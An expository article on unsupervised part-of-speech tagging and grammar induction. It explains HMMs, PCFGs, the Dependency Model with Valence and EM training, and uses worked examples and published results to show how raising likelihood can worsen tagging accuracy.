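# Unsupervised tagging and grammar induction: when higher likelihood gave worse linguistic structure

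## How can tags and parse trees be learned from unlabeled text?

Researchers in unsupervised part-of-speech tagging and grammar induction try to recover the grammatical analysis of a language from plain text. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. A parser finds the tree of phrases, or of links between words, that makes up the structure of a sentence. Engineers usually build both by training a program on sentences that linguists have analyzed by hand. From about 1990, several groups tried to do without the hand analysis. They wrote down a statistical model in which hidden tags or trees generate the words, then adjusted its probabilities to make the text as probable as they could. They hoped the hidden categories of the best-fitting model would match the linguists' categories.

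Training on unlabeled text often made the text more probable under the model while moving the tags or parse trees away from the ones linguists intended. In *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, Johnson (2007) treated the poor results of the standard training procedure as common knowledge in the field. The explanation depends on what the models were, what quantity training increased, and how researchers scored the results.

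### Tags, trees and treebanks

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class in a particular sentence. In a newspaper sentence that begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers", annotators at the University of Pennsylvania tagged *managers* as a plural noun, *buck* as a present-tense verb, *up* as a particle and *nervous* as an adjective. *Buck* is a noun in other sentences, and the program that first tagged this one had marked *up* as a preposition.

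Parse trees come in two main kinds. A phrase-structure tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Klein and Manning, in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, use the example "Factory payrolls fell in September", which divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase containing a prepositional phrase, written ((Factory payrolls) (fell (in September))). A dependency tree links each word to the one word it depends on, called its head, without grouping words into phrases. In the same sentence, *Factory* depends on *payrolls*, *payrolls* and *in* depend on *fell*, *September* depends on *in*, and *fell* depends on an artificial symbol, ROOT. Because each word has one head, a dependency tree has as many links as the sentence has words.

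A treebank is a corpus of sentences that people have annotated with parse trees. Researchers call the human tags or trees the gold standard when they compare a system's output with them. Most of the English experiments on this subject used the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus 1993) describes it at the end of its first phase. By November 1992, the project had tagged about 4.9 million words, using 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs. It had also annotated about 2.9 million of those words with skeletal phrase-structure trees.

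Annotating text by hand was slow. In an early experiment, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took 44 minutes to tag 1,000 words from scratch, and 20 minutes to correct the same amount of automatically tagged text. Parse trees took longer to learn and to correct. After three or four months' practice, the slower annotators corrected about 750 words of simplified tree structure an hour and the faster ones well over 1,000. Marcus estimated that a team of five part-timers could get through about 2.5 million words a year. These correction speeds relied on an existing English tagger and parser to produce the first draft. Anyone starting on a language without such tools had to write the guidelines and then tag from scratch at the slower rate.

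Cost was one of several motives. Klein and Manning mention researchers who wanted a first draft for new treebanks, and others who wanted evidence against the "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that the sentences children hear contain too little information to teach them syntax. Some were studying language acquisition, and some only wanted better language models, which predict text. For predicting text, assigning the text a higher probability is an improvement whatever the hidden trees look like, but researchers who want to recover the trees are using that probability as a stand-in for the trees' accuracy, which they cannot measure without a treebank.

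### Three models of hidden structure

The hidden Markov model (HMM) is the usual model for tags. It has one hidden state per word. Each state depends only on the state before it, and each word depends only on its own state. For a sentence with words x₁ … xₙ and hidden states y₁ … yₙ, with y₀ standing for the start of the sentence,

P(x, y) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | yᵢ₋₁) · P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

The first factor is a transition probability and the second an emission probability. Suppose a model with two states, noun and verb, has these made-up probabilities for the sentence "dogs run": 80 percent of sentences start with a noun, a noun is followed by a verb 70 percent of the time and by another noun 30 percent, *dogs* accounts for 1 percent of nouns and is never a verb, and *run* accounts for 0.2 percent of nouns and 1 percent of verbs. The sentence then has probability 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.000056 with the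 tags noun–verb, and 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0000048 with the tags noun–noun.

Some taggers, such as the one in Merialdo (1994), *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, condition each tag on the two tags before it, replacing the transition probability above with P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁). With Merialdo's 76 tags, the transitions alone have 76 × 76 × 75 = 433,200 free parameters.

For phrase-structure trees the standard model is the probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). It consists of rewrite rules such as S → NP VP, "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules that rewrite the same symbol add up to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it:

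P(tree) = ∏ P(rule), over every use of a rule in the tree

For "Factory payrolls fell in September", the probability of the parse tree is P(S → NP VP) · P(NP → NN NNS) · P(VP → VBD PP) · P(PP → IN NN), multiplied by five more factors, one for each word given its tag. NN, NNS, VBD and IN are the Penn tags for a singular noun, a plural noun, a past-tense verb and a preposition. In the classical PCFG, each rule probability is a separate number in a table. Grammars that compute these numbers with a neural network came much later.

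Klein and Manning designed the Dependency Model with Valence (DMV) for dependency trees. Valence is the number and kind of dependents a word takes. Earlier dependency models had no means of representing it: having learned that nouns to the left of a verb attach to the verb, such a model would attach both nouns in a noun–noun–verb sequence, because nothing in it could express that a verb has one subject. In the DMV, generation starts from ROOT and works outward from each head. On each side of a head the model makes a yes-or-no decision whether to stop. If it does not stop, it picks a dependent, generates everything below that dependent, and decides again. The stopping probability depends on the head h, on the direction, and on whether the head already has a dependent on that side (written adj below). With D(h) for the part of the tree under h, and a for a dependent of h,

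P(D(h)) = ∏ over left and right of { ∏ₐ P(go on | h, dir, adj) · P(a | h, dir) · P(D(a)) } · P(stop | h, dir, adj)

In the example, the model makes six decisions for the verb *fell* itself: continue to the right, choose a preposition, stop on the right, continue to the left, choose a plural noun, and stop on the left. The model uses different probabilities for a past-tense verb stopping on the left before and after it has a subject, so it can learn that a second noun should attach elsewhere.

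The DMV generates word classes rather than words. In most of their experiments, Klein and Manning gave it the treebank's part-of-speech tags, so the parser's "unlabeled" input had in fact been labeled by annotators. They used classes because an earlier model by Paskin, trained on over 30 million words of raw newswire, had linked words that occur together because of their topic, such as *congress* and *bill*. Its trees matched the gold standard slightly less often than randomly chosen trees.

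### Likelihood, and how EM raises it

All three models assign a probability to words and hidden structure together. Unlabeled text supplies only the words. The likelihood is the probability of the words alone, which one gets by adding up the probabilities of every hidden structure that could lie behind them:

P(x) = Σ_y P(x, y)

For "dogs run" the sum has two terms and is 0.0000608. Training by maximum likelihood means looking for the parameters that maximize the product of these sums over all sentences in the corpus.

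A real sentence has too many structures to list. Twenty words and 36 tags allow 36²⁰ sequences, about 10³¹. The forward algorithm gets the same total by working from left to right and keeping, for each position t and state j, one number αₜ(j): the probability of the first t words with state j at position t. Each new number is a sum over the states at the previous position,

αₜ(j) = Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) · P(j | i) · P(xₜ | j)

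and for the twenty-word sentence this takes about 26,000 such terms. A matching backward pass gives βₜ(i), the probability of all the words after position t given state i at t.

Expectation-maximization (EM) is the standard way to raise the likelihood. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, named the procedure, gave its general theory, and pointed out that others had found special cases of it many times before. One of these was the forward-backward, or Baum-Welch, algorithm for HMMs. If the tags were visible, we could fit an HMM by counting, for example, how often a verb follows a noun and how many of the verbs are *run*. EM replaces the missing counts with expected ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the cycle as follows.

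1. Start from some initial probabilities.
2. In the expectation step, or E-step, compute for each position t the posterior probability (the probability given all the words) that state i stands at t and state j at t + 1. This is αₜ(i) · P(j | i) · P(xₜ₊₁ | j) · βₜ₊₁(j), divided by the likelihood of the sentence. Adding it up over all positions gives the expected number of moves from i to j. The expected number of times that state j emits word w comes in the same way from αₜ(j) · βₜ(j).
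3. In the maximization step, or M-step, treat the expected counts as if they were real. The new P(j | i) is the expected number of moves from i to j over the expected number of moves out of i. The new P(w | j) is the expected number of times j emits w over the expected number of times the model is in j.
4. Go back to the E-step with the new probabilities, and repeat until they settle.

With the figures above, "dogs run" adds 0.000056 / 0.0000608 = 0.92 to the count of noun–verb moves and 0.08 to the count of noun–noun moves.

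For a PCFG, the same cycle estimates the probabilities of rules. The inside-outside algorithm computes two probabilities for each symbol and each stretch of words. The inside probability is the probability that the symbol rewrites as exactly those words, and the outside probability is the probability of generating the rest of the sentence around that symbol. To get the expected count of a rule A → B C in a sentence, the algorithm multiplies the outside probability of A, the probability of the rule, and the inside probabilities of B and C. It sums these products over all the places where the rule could apply and divides by the probability of the sentence. The M-step then divides the count of each rule by the total for its left-hand symbol. The DMV can be written as a PCFG, and Klein and Manning also train it with inside-outside. To estimate the probability that a head stops on the left once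 it has a dependent there, they roughly divide the expected number of times it stopped in that situation by the expected number of times it could have stopped or taken another dependent.

That the likelihood never falls from one cycle to the next takes only a few lines to show. Write z for the hidden structure and θ for the parameters. For every z,

log P(x | θ) = log P(x, z | θ) − log P(z | x, θ)

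Averaging both sides over all z, with each z weighted by its posterior probability under the old parameters, leaves the left side unchanged because it contains no z. The right side becomes Q(θ) − H(θ), where Q is the average log-probability of words and structure together and H is the average log of the posterior. The M-step picks the θ with the highest Q, so Q cannot go down. H is highest at the old parameters, because an average of log-probabilities is highest when the probabilities equal the weights (a form of Jensen's inequality). Changing θ therefore cannot raise H, and since H is subtracted, the likelihood cannot go down.

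EM is not guaranteed to find the best parameters overall. It can settle at a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters raises the likelihood, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting values are very important in practice. The proof also concerns only log P(x | θ), from which the hidden structure has been summed out.

### One step by hand

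An HMM tagger without transitions uses no context. It generates each word by drawing a tag and then a word given that tag. In this example, the corpus has eighteen words: *dog* 6 times, *eat* 2 times and *run* 10 times. A dictionary allows *dog* only as a noun, *eat* only as a verb and *run* as either. Initially, the options for each choice are equally likely.

In the E-step, each of the ten tokens of *run* has a posterior probability of (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2 of being a noun. The expected counts are therefore 5 for *run* as a noun and 5 for *run* as a verb, which brings the expected totals to 11 nouns and 7 verbs. The M-step computes new probabilities from these counts.

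| | Uniform start | After one EM step |
|---|---|---|
| P(noun) | 1/2 | 11/18 |
| P(*dog* given noun) | 1/2 | 6/11 |
| P(*run* given noun) | 1/2 | 5/11 |
| P(*eat* given verb) | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| P(*run* given verb) | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| P(*dog*) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| P(*eat*) | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| P(*run*) | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Log-likelihood of the corpus | −26.0 bits | −24.3 bits |

The log-likelihood, 6 log₂ P(*dog*) + 2 log₂ P(*eat*) + 10 log₂ P(*run*), has gone up by 1.7 bits. Another step changes nothing, because the posterior for *run* is now (5/18) / (10/18), again one half. This is a global optimum, because the three word probabilities now equal the words' shares of the corpus (6/18, 2/18 and 10/18), which gives the highest possible likelihood.

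But the tagging of *run* has not changed. If EM had started from different values and assigned k of the ten tokens to the noun, P(noun) · P(*run* | noun) would be k/18 and the verb's part would be (10 − k)/18. These add up to 10/18 whatever k is, so every split from 0 to 10 has a log-likelihood of −24.3 bits, and EM keeps whichever split the starting values implied. Suppose an annotator would label seven of the ten tokens as verbs. A tagger with k = 4 finds the verb more probable, so it tags every *run* as a verb and gets 15 of the 18 words right. A tagger with k = 6 tags every *run* as a noun and gets 11 right. Both have the same likelihood because it measures how well a tagger predicts the words, not whether its tags are correct.

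Hidden categories are sometimes better determined than this. Dempster and colleagues illustrate EM with 197 animals in four visible classes of 125, 18, 20 and 34. The class of 125 mixes two hidden groups, much as *run* mixes nouns and verbs. EM has a single right answer to find because the genetic model requires one of the hidden groups to have the same probability as the visible class of 34. It goes from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.6268 in a few steps. The tagger has no such constraint linking the nouns among the *run* tokens to anything visible.

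An HMM connects words through their neighbors. If *dog* and some tokens of *run* often follow *the*, assigning them to the same state lets them share transition probabilities, which raises the likelihood. The method could learn parts of speech this way. But any grouping that helps predict the next word also raises the likelihood, whether or not a linguist would recognize it. Merialdo pointed out that maximum-likelihood training assumes the correct model is the one whose tags best predict the word sequence.

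### How much help the tagger gets, and how to score it

Experiments called "unsupervised" differ a lot in how much annotators contributed. In the strictest setting, the tagger gets only the words and the number of states. Johnson ran his experiments this way on the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text. The learned states have only numbers, so the experimenter has to match them to tags afterwards.

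More commonly, the tagger also gets a tag dictionary, which lists the tags each word may take. The model sets P(word | tag) to zero for every pair the dictionary excludes, and EM keeps it at zero. The dictionary helps a great deal. Merialdo compiled his from the tagged corpus itself, about a million words of Associated Press text, so each word had only the tags it actually took there. Nearly half of the words in running text then had one possible tag and about a quarter had two, and choosing at random among the permitted tags was already right 77.0 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent is therefore a much weaker result with such a dictionary than without one. Johnson calls work that uses a dictionary semi-supervised, and cites Banko and Moore's finding that accuracy depends strongly on how ambiguous the dictionary is.

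The setting that gives the learner the most information adds some tagged text. Merialdo estimated probabilities from the tag and word counts in a tagged sample, which ranged from 100 sentences to all 40,186 that he had for training. He smoothed the probabilities by mixing in uniform distributions, so that a tag sequence missing from the sample would not get a probability of zero. He then used them as the starting point for EM on the words of the full training text, without their tags. As with a dictionary, the states are named tags from the start, and the score is the percentage of words tagged correctly.

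The hidden states learned from unlabeled text have no tag names, so scoring a tagger requires a rule for matching states to gold tags. Two rules are common. Many-to-one accuracy is the share of words tagged correctly when each state is mapped to the gold tag it most often coincides with, so several states may share a tag. One-to-one accuracy is the same share when each gold tag is matched to at most one state. Suppose a text has ten nouns and ten verbs, and a tagger puts the verbs in one state and splits the nouns evenly between two others. Its many-to-one accuracy is 100 percent, but its one-to-one accuracy is 75 percent because one of the noun states has no tag left to match.

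Dependency trees are scored by attachment accuracy, the share of words whose predicted head matches the gold head. Some papers also report undirected accuracy, which counts a link as correct even if the head and dependent are swapped. The difference can be large. If each word of "Factory payrolls fell in September" is attached to the word before it, and the first word to ROOT, two of the five links are correct under the directed score and four under the undirected score.

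Bracket F1 measures how closely a predicted phrase-structure tree matches the gold tree. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted phrases that are in the gold tree) and recall (the share of gold phrases that the parser found), which equals twice the number of shared phrases divided by the total number of phrases in both trees. The example sentence has four gold phrases of more than one word, counting the sentence itself. A mechanical tree that always splits off the first word, (Factory (payrolls (fell (in September)))), also has four, and three of them are correct, so it gets an F1 of 75 percent without any learning. English branches to the right so regularly that baselines like this one are hard to beat, and an induced grammar's F1 is hard to interpret without the mechanical tree's score on the same sentences. For supervised parsers, the University of Notre Dame's *Statistical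 Parsing* (2017), a set of course notes, gives 73 percent for a plain PCFG trained on the Penn Treebank and over 90 percent for the best systems of the time.

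## How did tagging accuracy fall while likelihood rose?

Merialdo wanted to find the best use for untagged text when some hand-tagged text is available. Annotators at the University of Lancaster had tagged his 42,186 Associated Press sentences by hand with 159 tags, which he merged into 76. He kept 2,000 sentences (45,583 words) for testing and trained on the other 40,186. Because his dictionary also covered the test sentences, it listed the right tag for every test word.

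He ran EM on the words of all the training sentences from several starting points. Each column of the table shows the results from one starting point, either a model estimated from the given number of tagged sentences or, where there were none, a uniform model. The figures are the percentage of test words tagged correctly.

| EM iterations | No tagged sentences | 100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | All 40,186 |
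|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 80.5 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| 2 | 81.8 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 |

EM helped most when the tagger started from uniform probabilities, adding 9.6 points of accuracy in ten iterations. Merialdo ran this case for fifty iterations on a million words of untagged text, with the dictionary supplied, but the error rate stayed above the 10 percent he got by counting in 100 tagged sentences. Those sentences contain fewer than 2,500 words, which an annotator could tag in less than two hours at the speed Marcus recorded for tagging Penn Treebank text from scratch.

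With 100 tagged sentences, EM raised tagging accuracy by three points, and most of that gain lasted. With 2,000, accuracy rose 0.4 points in the first iteration, lost that gain by the third, and ended a full point below its starting value. Merialdo wrote that with more than 5,000 tagged sentences, even the first iteration makes the tagging worse. With 5,000, the first iteration added 0.1 points and the second reversed that gain. With 10,000, the first iteration left accuracy unchanged to one decimal place, and with 20,000 or more, accuracy fell immediately.

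In the last column, EM ran on the same tagged sentences that had supplied the starting counts, but with the tags removed. Ten iterations raised the number of errors on the test sentences from 1,365 to 2,183, an increase of 60 percent.

### Why the two can part

Merialdo tracked likelihood using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point. Perplexity falls whenever the likelihood of the text rises. He pointed out that EM is certain to improve perplexity, but that perplexity is not necessarily connected to tagging accuracy, and training can improve one while damaging the other.

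The arithmetic behind this is short. For words x with gold tags y,

log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x)

Counting in tagged text picks the parameters that maximize log P(x, y), the log probability of the words and their tags together, which equals log P(x) + log P(y | x). EM on the same text without its tags raises only log P(x). Since the sum is already at its maximum, any gain in log P(x) must come with a loss at least as large in log P(y | x), the log probability of the annotators' tags given the words, which a tagger relies on to choose tags. The argument is only approximate for Merialdo's taggers because he smoothed the counts. A lower probability for the annotators' tags also does not always change which tag ranks first, though it evidently often did in his last column.

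He checked whether his method of choosing tags from the model caused the drop in accuracy. One can choose the most probable tag sequence for the whole sentence, or the most probable tag for each word separately. Over ten iterations, the two methods never differed by more than 16 errors in 45,583 words.

Merialdo also tried limiting how much EM could change the model. Fred Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition at IBM, had suggested constraining the probabilities, reasoning that a model with fewer free parameters needs less data. Merialdo fixed P(tag | word) for the 1,000 most frequent words, whose tagged counts were already reliable. After ten iterations this tagger made 1,784 errors, against 2,183 for the unconstrained one. The constraint prevented about half of the errors EM had added, which suggests that much of the harm came from EM redistributing common words among their permitted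 tags. Taggers trained without a dictionary show this tendency more clearly. Keeping the overall frequency of each tag fixed helped much less. A simpler model, where each tag depends only on the one before, started with 1,429 errors and after ten iterations made 2,141 with this constraint and 2,196 without it. Merialdo tested both constraints only on models that began from all the tagged text.

The result was awkward because speech recognizers routinely used the same training procedure with success. Merialdo guessed, without testing it, that the smoothing effect of EM does more harm in tagging because words relate to tags much more exactly than sounds relate to the speech signal.

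### Where the tagger starts

Merialdo got 86.6 percent accuracy from a dictionary and untagged text, well below a result from 1992. In *A Practical Part-of-Speech Tagger*, Cutting, Kupiec and colleagues reported an accuracy above 96 percent for a tagger built at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, which required only "a lexicon and some unlabeled training text". They trained it for eight iterations on half of the Brown corpus, about 500,000 words, and tested it on the other half.

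Unlike Merialdo's tagger, the Xerox tagger pooled words that could take the same set of tags, so a rare word shared its statistics with all the others in its class. Kupiec had found that such pooling reduces the 50,000 words of the Brown corpus to about 400 classes. The Xerox tagger's developers could also bias the starting probabilities by hand. They gave the example of *to*, which is either an infinitive marker or a preposition. No other class of words can take either tag, so with uniform starting values EM could not distinguish the two states. The developers therefore made the infinitive marker strongly favor a following uninflected verb or adverb. EM could still override this bias if the text contained enough evidence against it.

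In *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, Elworthy (1994) criticized Cutting and colleagues for not comparing their tagger with one trained on hand-tagged text, and for leaving it unclear how much of its 96 percent accuracy came from the hand-set biases. He therefore trained a model by counting in the LOB corpus, a tagged corpus of British English, and then degraded it in controlled ways. He replaced each word's tag probabilities with values that kept only the correct ranking of its tags, values that reflected only how common each tag was overall, or equal values. Separately, he either kept the transition probabilities or made them all equal. From each starting point he ran thirty iterations of Baum-Welch re-estimation, which is EM for an HMM, and recorded the best accuracy reached during them.

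| Starting word probabilities | Transitions from tagged text | Transitions all equal |
|---|---|---|
| From tagged text | 95.96 | 94.06 |
| Correct ranking of tags only | 95.40 | 94.06 |
| Overall tag frequencies only | 90.52 | 66.51 |
| All equal | 92.96 | 75.49 |

These figures are for one of Elworthy's three test texts. They are lower than Merialdo's partly because Elworthy scored only ambiguous words, those with more than one possible tag. If a fraction a of the words is ambiguous and the tagger gets a share p of them right, its overall accuracy is 1 − a + pa. About 32 percent of the words in this text were ambiguous, so 95.96 percent on ambiguous words corresponds to 98.69 percent overall, and 75.49 percent corresponds to about 92 percent.

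Giving every ambiguous word its most frequent tag scored 89.22 percent. EM that started without useful word or transition probabilities did worse, even though Elworthy counted its best iteration, which can be identified only by checking against gold tags. Useful starting values for either set of probabilities were enough to get past 90 percent. A ranking of each word's tags by frequency worked almost as well as exact probabilities, and a printed dictionary that lists parts of speech in order of frequency could supply that ranking. Elworthy placed the Xerox tagger somewhere in the middle of his range of starting conditions, because its developers had biased both sets of probabilities without estimating either from tagged text.

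Starting from the tagged counts gave the best result on all three texts, including one from a section of the corpus that the counts had not covered.

To find out when EM helps, Elworthy ran 24 more tests on Penn Treebank text, each with ten iterations. He varied the damage to the starting model and the similarity between the tagged training text and the text to be tagged. Accuracy followed three patterns. In the one he called classical, it rose more or less steadily. In the early maximum pattern, it rose for two to four iterations and then fell. In the initial maximum pattern, it was highest after the first iteration and then fell.

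The quality of the initial word probabilities mostly predicted which pattern a run followed. All twelve runs that began with spoiled word probabilities were classical, with accuracy generally rising. The two runs that had good word probabilities, good transitions and the same text as in training showed an initial maximum, with accuracy falling from the start. Nine of the other ten showed an early maximum, with accuracy rising briefly and then falling. Elworthy attributed the brief rise to EM working out tags for words missing from the dictionary, which outweighed the damage elsewhere for a few iterations. Merialdo's results fit the same scheme: the uniform start is classical, the columns for 100 to 5,000 sentences have an early maximum, and the larger samples decline immediately or nearly so.

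Rising accuracy was therefore not a sign of a good tagger. When the test text was identical to the training text, the runs that kept improving peaked at 73 to 87 percent accuracy on ambiguous words, while the runs that declined had peaked at 91 to 93 percent. Elworthy thought EM was moving toward a model of similar quality in every case, so accuracy rose if the starting model was poor and fell if it was good. Merialdo's results fit this explanation, since the accuracy gap between the worst and best starting models shrank from 20 points to 8.6 after ten iterations.

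To decide when to stop EM, Elworthy tried perplexity, the average probability of the candidate tags, and a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. None of them predicted accuracy well, and he suspected that there might be no way to find the stopping point without information from outside the model and the text. Merialdo recommended tagging as much text as possible, starting EM from the counts, and checking each iteration against held-out tagged text until accuracy drops. That works, but as Brill pointed out in *Unsupervised Learning of Disambiguation Rules for Part of Speech Tagging*, it needs the annotation that unsupervised training was meant to avoid.

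### What the dictionary contributed

Brill replaced EM with a method that learns rules. If words that can only be nouns follow *the* much more often than words that can only be verbs, it learns to tag an ambiguous word after *the* as a noun. He reported 95.1 percent accuracy on the Penn Treebank from a dictionary and 120,000 words of untagged text, far above Merialdo's 86.6 percent. But choosing at random among the tags his dictionary allowed gave 90.7 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for Merialdo. The tag sets differed, which may account for some of the gap.

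Banko and Moore found another reason in *Part of Speech Tagging in Context* (2004). Published accuracies for taggers of this kind ranged from 87 to 96 percent, but the researchers had used different texts, tag sets and dictionaries. Banko and Moore reimplemented several of the taggers and tested them on the same sections of the Penn Treebank, with one dictionary that listed every tag each word had received anywhere in the treebank. To their surprise, all the methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. Brill then told them that his dictionary had left out some of the possible tags, which his published reports had not stated explicitly.

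The full dictionary contained a lot of noise. Annotators had once mistakenly tagged *The* as a verb, tagged every word in titles such as "The People Next Door" as a proper noun, and occasionally marked *a* as a symbol. In *Type-Supervised Hidden Markov Models for Part-of-Speech Tagging with Incomplete Tag Dictionaries*, Garrette and Baldridge (2012) counted seven tags for *a* in their training data, although 99.9 percent of its occurrences are determiners. A learner that begins with uniform probabilities does not initially favor the determiner, and mistagging a word this common lowers accuracy considerably.

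Banko and Moore removed any tag that a word took in less than a certain share of its occurrences, and tuned the cutoff on held-out text.

| Tagger | Full dictionary | Filtered dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Merialdo's HMM | 71.9 | 93.9 |
| Kupiec's HMM with word classes | 77.1 | 95.9 |
| Brill's rule learner | 77.2 | 95.9 |

The filter raised accuracy by 19 to 22 points, several times the difference between any two of the methods. It helped the rule learner as much as the HMMs, so maximizing likelihood cannot explain the whole loss. The filter requires knowing how often each word takes each tag, which comes from tagged text or a human editor, as Banko and Moore acknowledged. Those frequencies are enough to give each word its most frequent tag, which scored 92.19 percent in their supervised tests. Learning from context added between two and four points to that score, though the comparison is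 loose because the dictionary for the unsupervised taggers covered every word in the test sections. Banko and Moore's automatic method of finding a better starting point added at most 0.7 points to the results with the filtered dictionary.

Cutting and colleagues built their dictionary from the tagged Brown corpus, which they also used for testing. Their paper does not mention any filtering, and Banko and Moore did not rerun that experiment, so we don't know how far a noisier dictionary would have lowered the 96 percent accuracy. Kupiec's tagger is the most similar one in the table, and it reached that level only with the filter. It is also unclear why Merialdo's HMM did so much better with his own dictionary, which by his description also kept every tag a word had received. He used a different text and tag set.

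A dictionary taken from the test corpus inflates a tagger's accuracy even if it is unfiltered. Garrette and Baldridge objected that such dictionaries include words and tags that occur only in the test sentences, so the experiments don't measure how well a tagger handles words missing from its dictionary. With an incomplete dictionary built without the tags of the test text, a plain HMM trained by EM tagged 63.5 percent of English words correctly. Better handling of the missing words raised accuracy to 82.1 percent.

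## Why does maximum likelihood spread words evenly across tags?

Without a tag dictionary, any word can go into any state, and EM sorts the vocabulary by likelihood alone. Johnson trained a 50-state HMM on the *Wall Street Journal* treebank, which has just over a million words. He ran EM ten times for 1,000 iterations each, starting from slightly different random probabilities because states that start out identical stay identical. On average, 62 percent of the words were tagged correctly under many-to-one matching and 40 percent under one-to-one matching.

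Johnson traced the gap between the two scores to the sizes of the states. Six gold tags (singular nouns, prepositions, proper nouns, determiners, adjectives and plural nouns) cover over 55 percent of the text, while any six of 50 equal-sized states would cover 12 percent. EM's states were much closer to equal in size than the gold tags, so several of them shared the nouns, which one-to-one matching penalizes.

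Johnson's figures also show roughly how much more evenly words were spread across the states than across the gold tags. The entropy of a labeling, H = −Σ p log₂ p over the shares p of its classes, is highest when all classes are the same size, and then equals log₂ of their number. Johnson reports that 2.71 bits of uncertainty about the state remain once the gold tag is known, and 1.75 bits about the tag once the state is known. Each figure is the entropy of one labeling minus the information the two labelings share, so the states had 0.96 bits more entropy than the tags. Doubling the number of equally used classes would add about the same amount.

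Two later groups got almost the same scores from plain EM on the treebank's 45 tags. Graça, Ganchev and colleagues (2014), in *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction*, got 62.4 percent many-to-one and 42.5 percent one-to-one accuracy from five random starts of 200 iterations. Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, got 62.6 percent many-to-one over ten starts. Graça and colleagues also ran EM on Portuguese, Bulgarian, Danish and Spanish, where one-to-one accuracy was 18 to 30 points below many-to-one. They write that these models usually fail by lumping rare categories together and splitting common ones.

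### Longer runs and fewer states

In Johnson's experiments, accuracy often dropped in the first few iterations, as it had in Merialdo's, but it began to recover after about 100 iterations and then improved fairly steadily. It could still change by around five points several hundred iterations into a run. Likelihood was still rising too, so for most of the run accuracy and likelihood rose together. Merialdo and Elworthy stopped after fifty iterations at most, too early to see such a recovery. We don't know whether their taggers, which had dictionaries, would have recovered.

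The ten runs had one-to-one accuracies between 38 and 45 percent, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a method works. Johnson thought EM had done better than its reputation suggested, since Haghighi and Klein had reported 41.3 percent for a more elaborate model with many additional features.

He then tried giving EM fewer states, so that it could not split the common categories as finely.

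| Hidden states | One-to-one accuracy | Many-to-one accuracy | Entropy of states minus entropy of gold tags (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 62 | +0.96 |
| 40 | 42 | 60 | +0.71 |
| 25 | 46 | 56 | +0.14 |
| 10 | 41 | 43 | −1.16 |

With 25 states, one-to-one accuracy rose by six points and many-to-one accuracy fell by six. Johnson deliberately gave up on the rare tags, which no longer had states of their own, to get more of the common ones right. The result matched the best of his Bayesian models, which used a sparse prior to favor unequal states, and a run took a quarter of the time. Many-to-one matching doesn't penalize splitting a tag across several states, but with ten states little splitting remains, so the two scores are nearly equal.

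### Ten sentences and four states

A small corpus shows how worse tags can give a higher likelihood. Its ten sentences, 18 words in all, are "the dog" four times, "a cat" four times, "wow" once and "soon" once. An annotator would use four tags: determiner for *the* and *a*, noun for *dog* and *cat*, interjection for *wow* and adverb for *soon*. We can fit an HMM to this tagging by counting. As in Johnson's models, we treat the end of a sentence as an extra state, so the model has to predict where sentences stop.

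Eight of the ten sentences begin with a determiner, half the determiners are *the*, a noun always follows, half the nouns are *dog*, and the sentence always ends there:

P(the dog) = 8/10 · 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 · 1 = 0.2

"A cat" also has probability 0.2, and "wow" and "soon" have 0.1 each. The log-likelihood of the corpus is

8 log₂ 0.2 + 2 log₂ 0.1 = −18.6 − 6.6 = −25.2 bits

Now use the four states differently: {*the*, *wow*, *soon*}, {*dog*}, {*a*} and {*cat*}. Six sentences begin in the mixed state. It produces *the* four times out of six, and it is followed by *dog* four times out of six and by the end of the sentence twice:

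P(the dog) = 6/10 · 4/6 · 4/6 = 0.267

P(a cat) = 4/10 = 0.4

P(wow) = P(soon) = 6/10 · 1/6 · 2/6 = 0.033

4 log₂ 0.267 + 4 log₂ 0.4 + 2 log₂ 0.033 = −7.6 − 5.3 − 9.8 = −22.7 bits

The second model makes the corpus more than five times as probable. The annotator's model gives "the cat" and "a dog" a probability of 0.2 each, although neither ever occurs, because its choice of noun doesn't depend on which determiner came before. The second model captures that dependence by having separate states for *dog* and *cat*. In exchange, it groups *wow* and *soon* with *the*, which lowers the corpus's probability less than merging *dog* and *cat* would, because *wow* and *soon* are rare. Every word has only one possible state in both models, so the expected counts equal the real ones, and EM would stay at either model if it started there.

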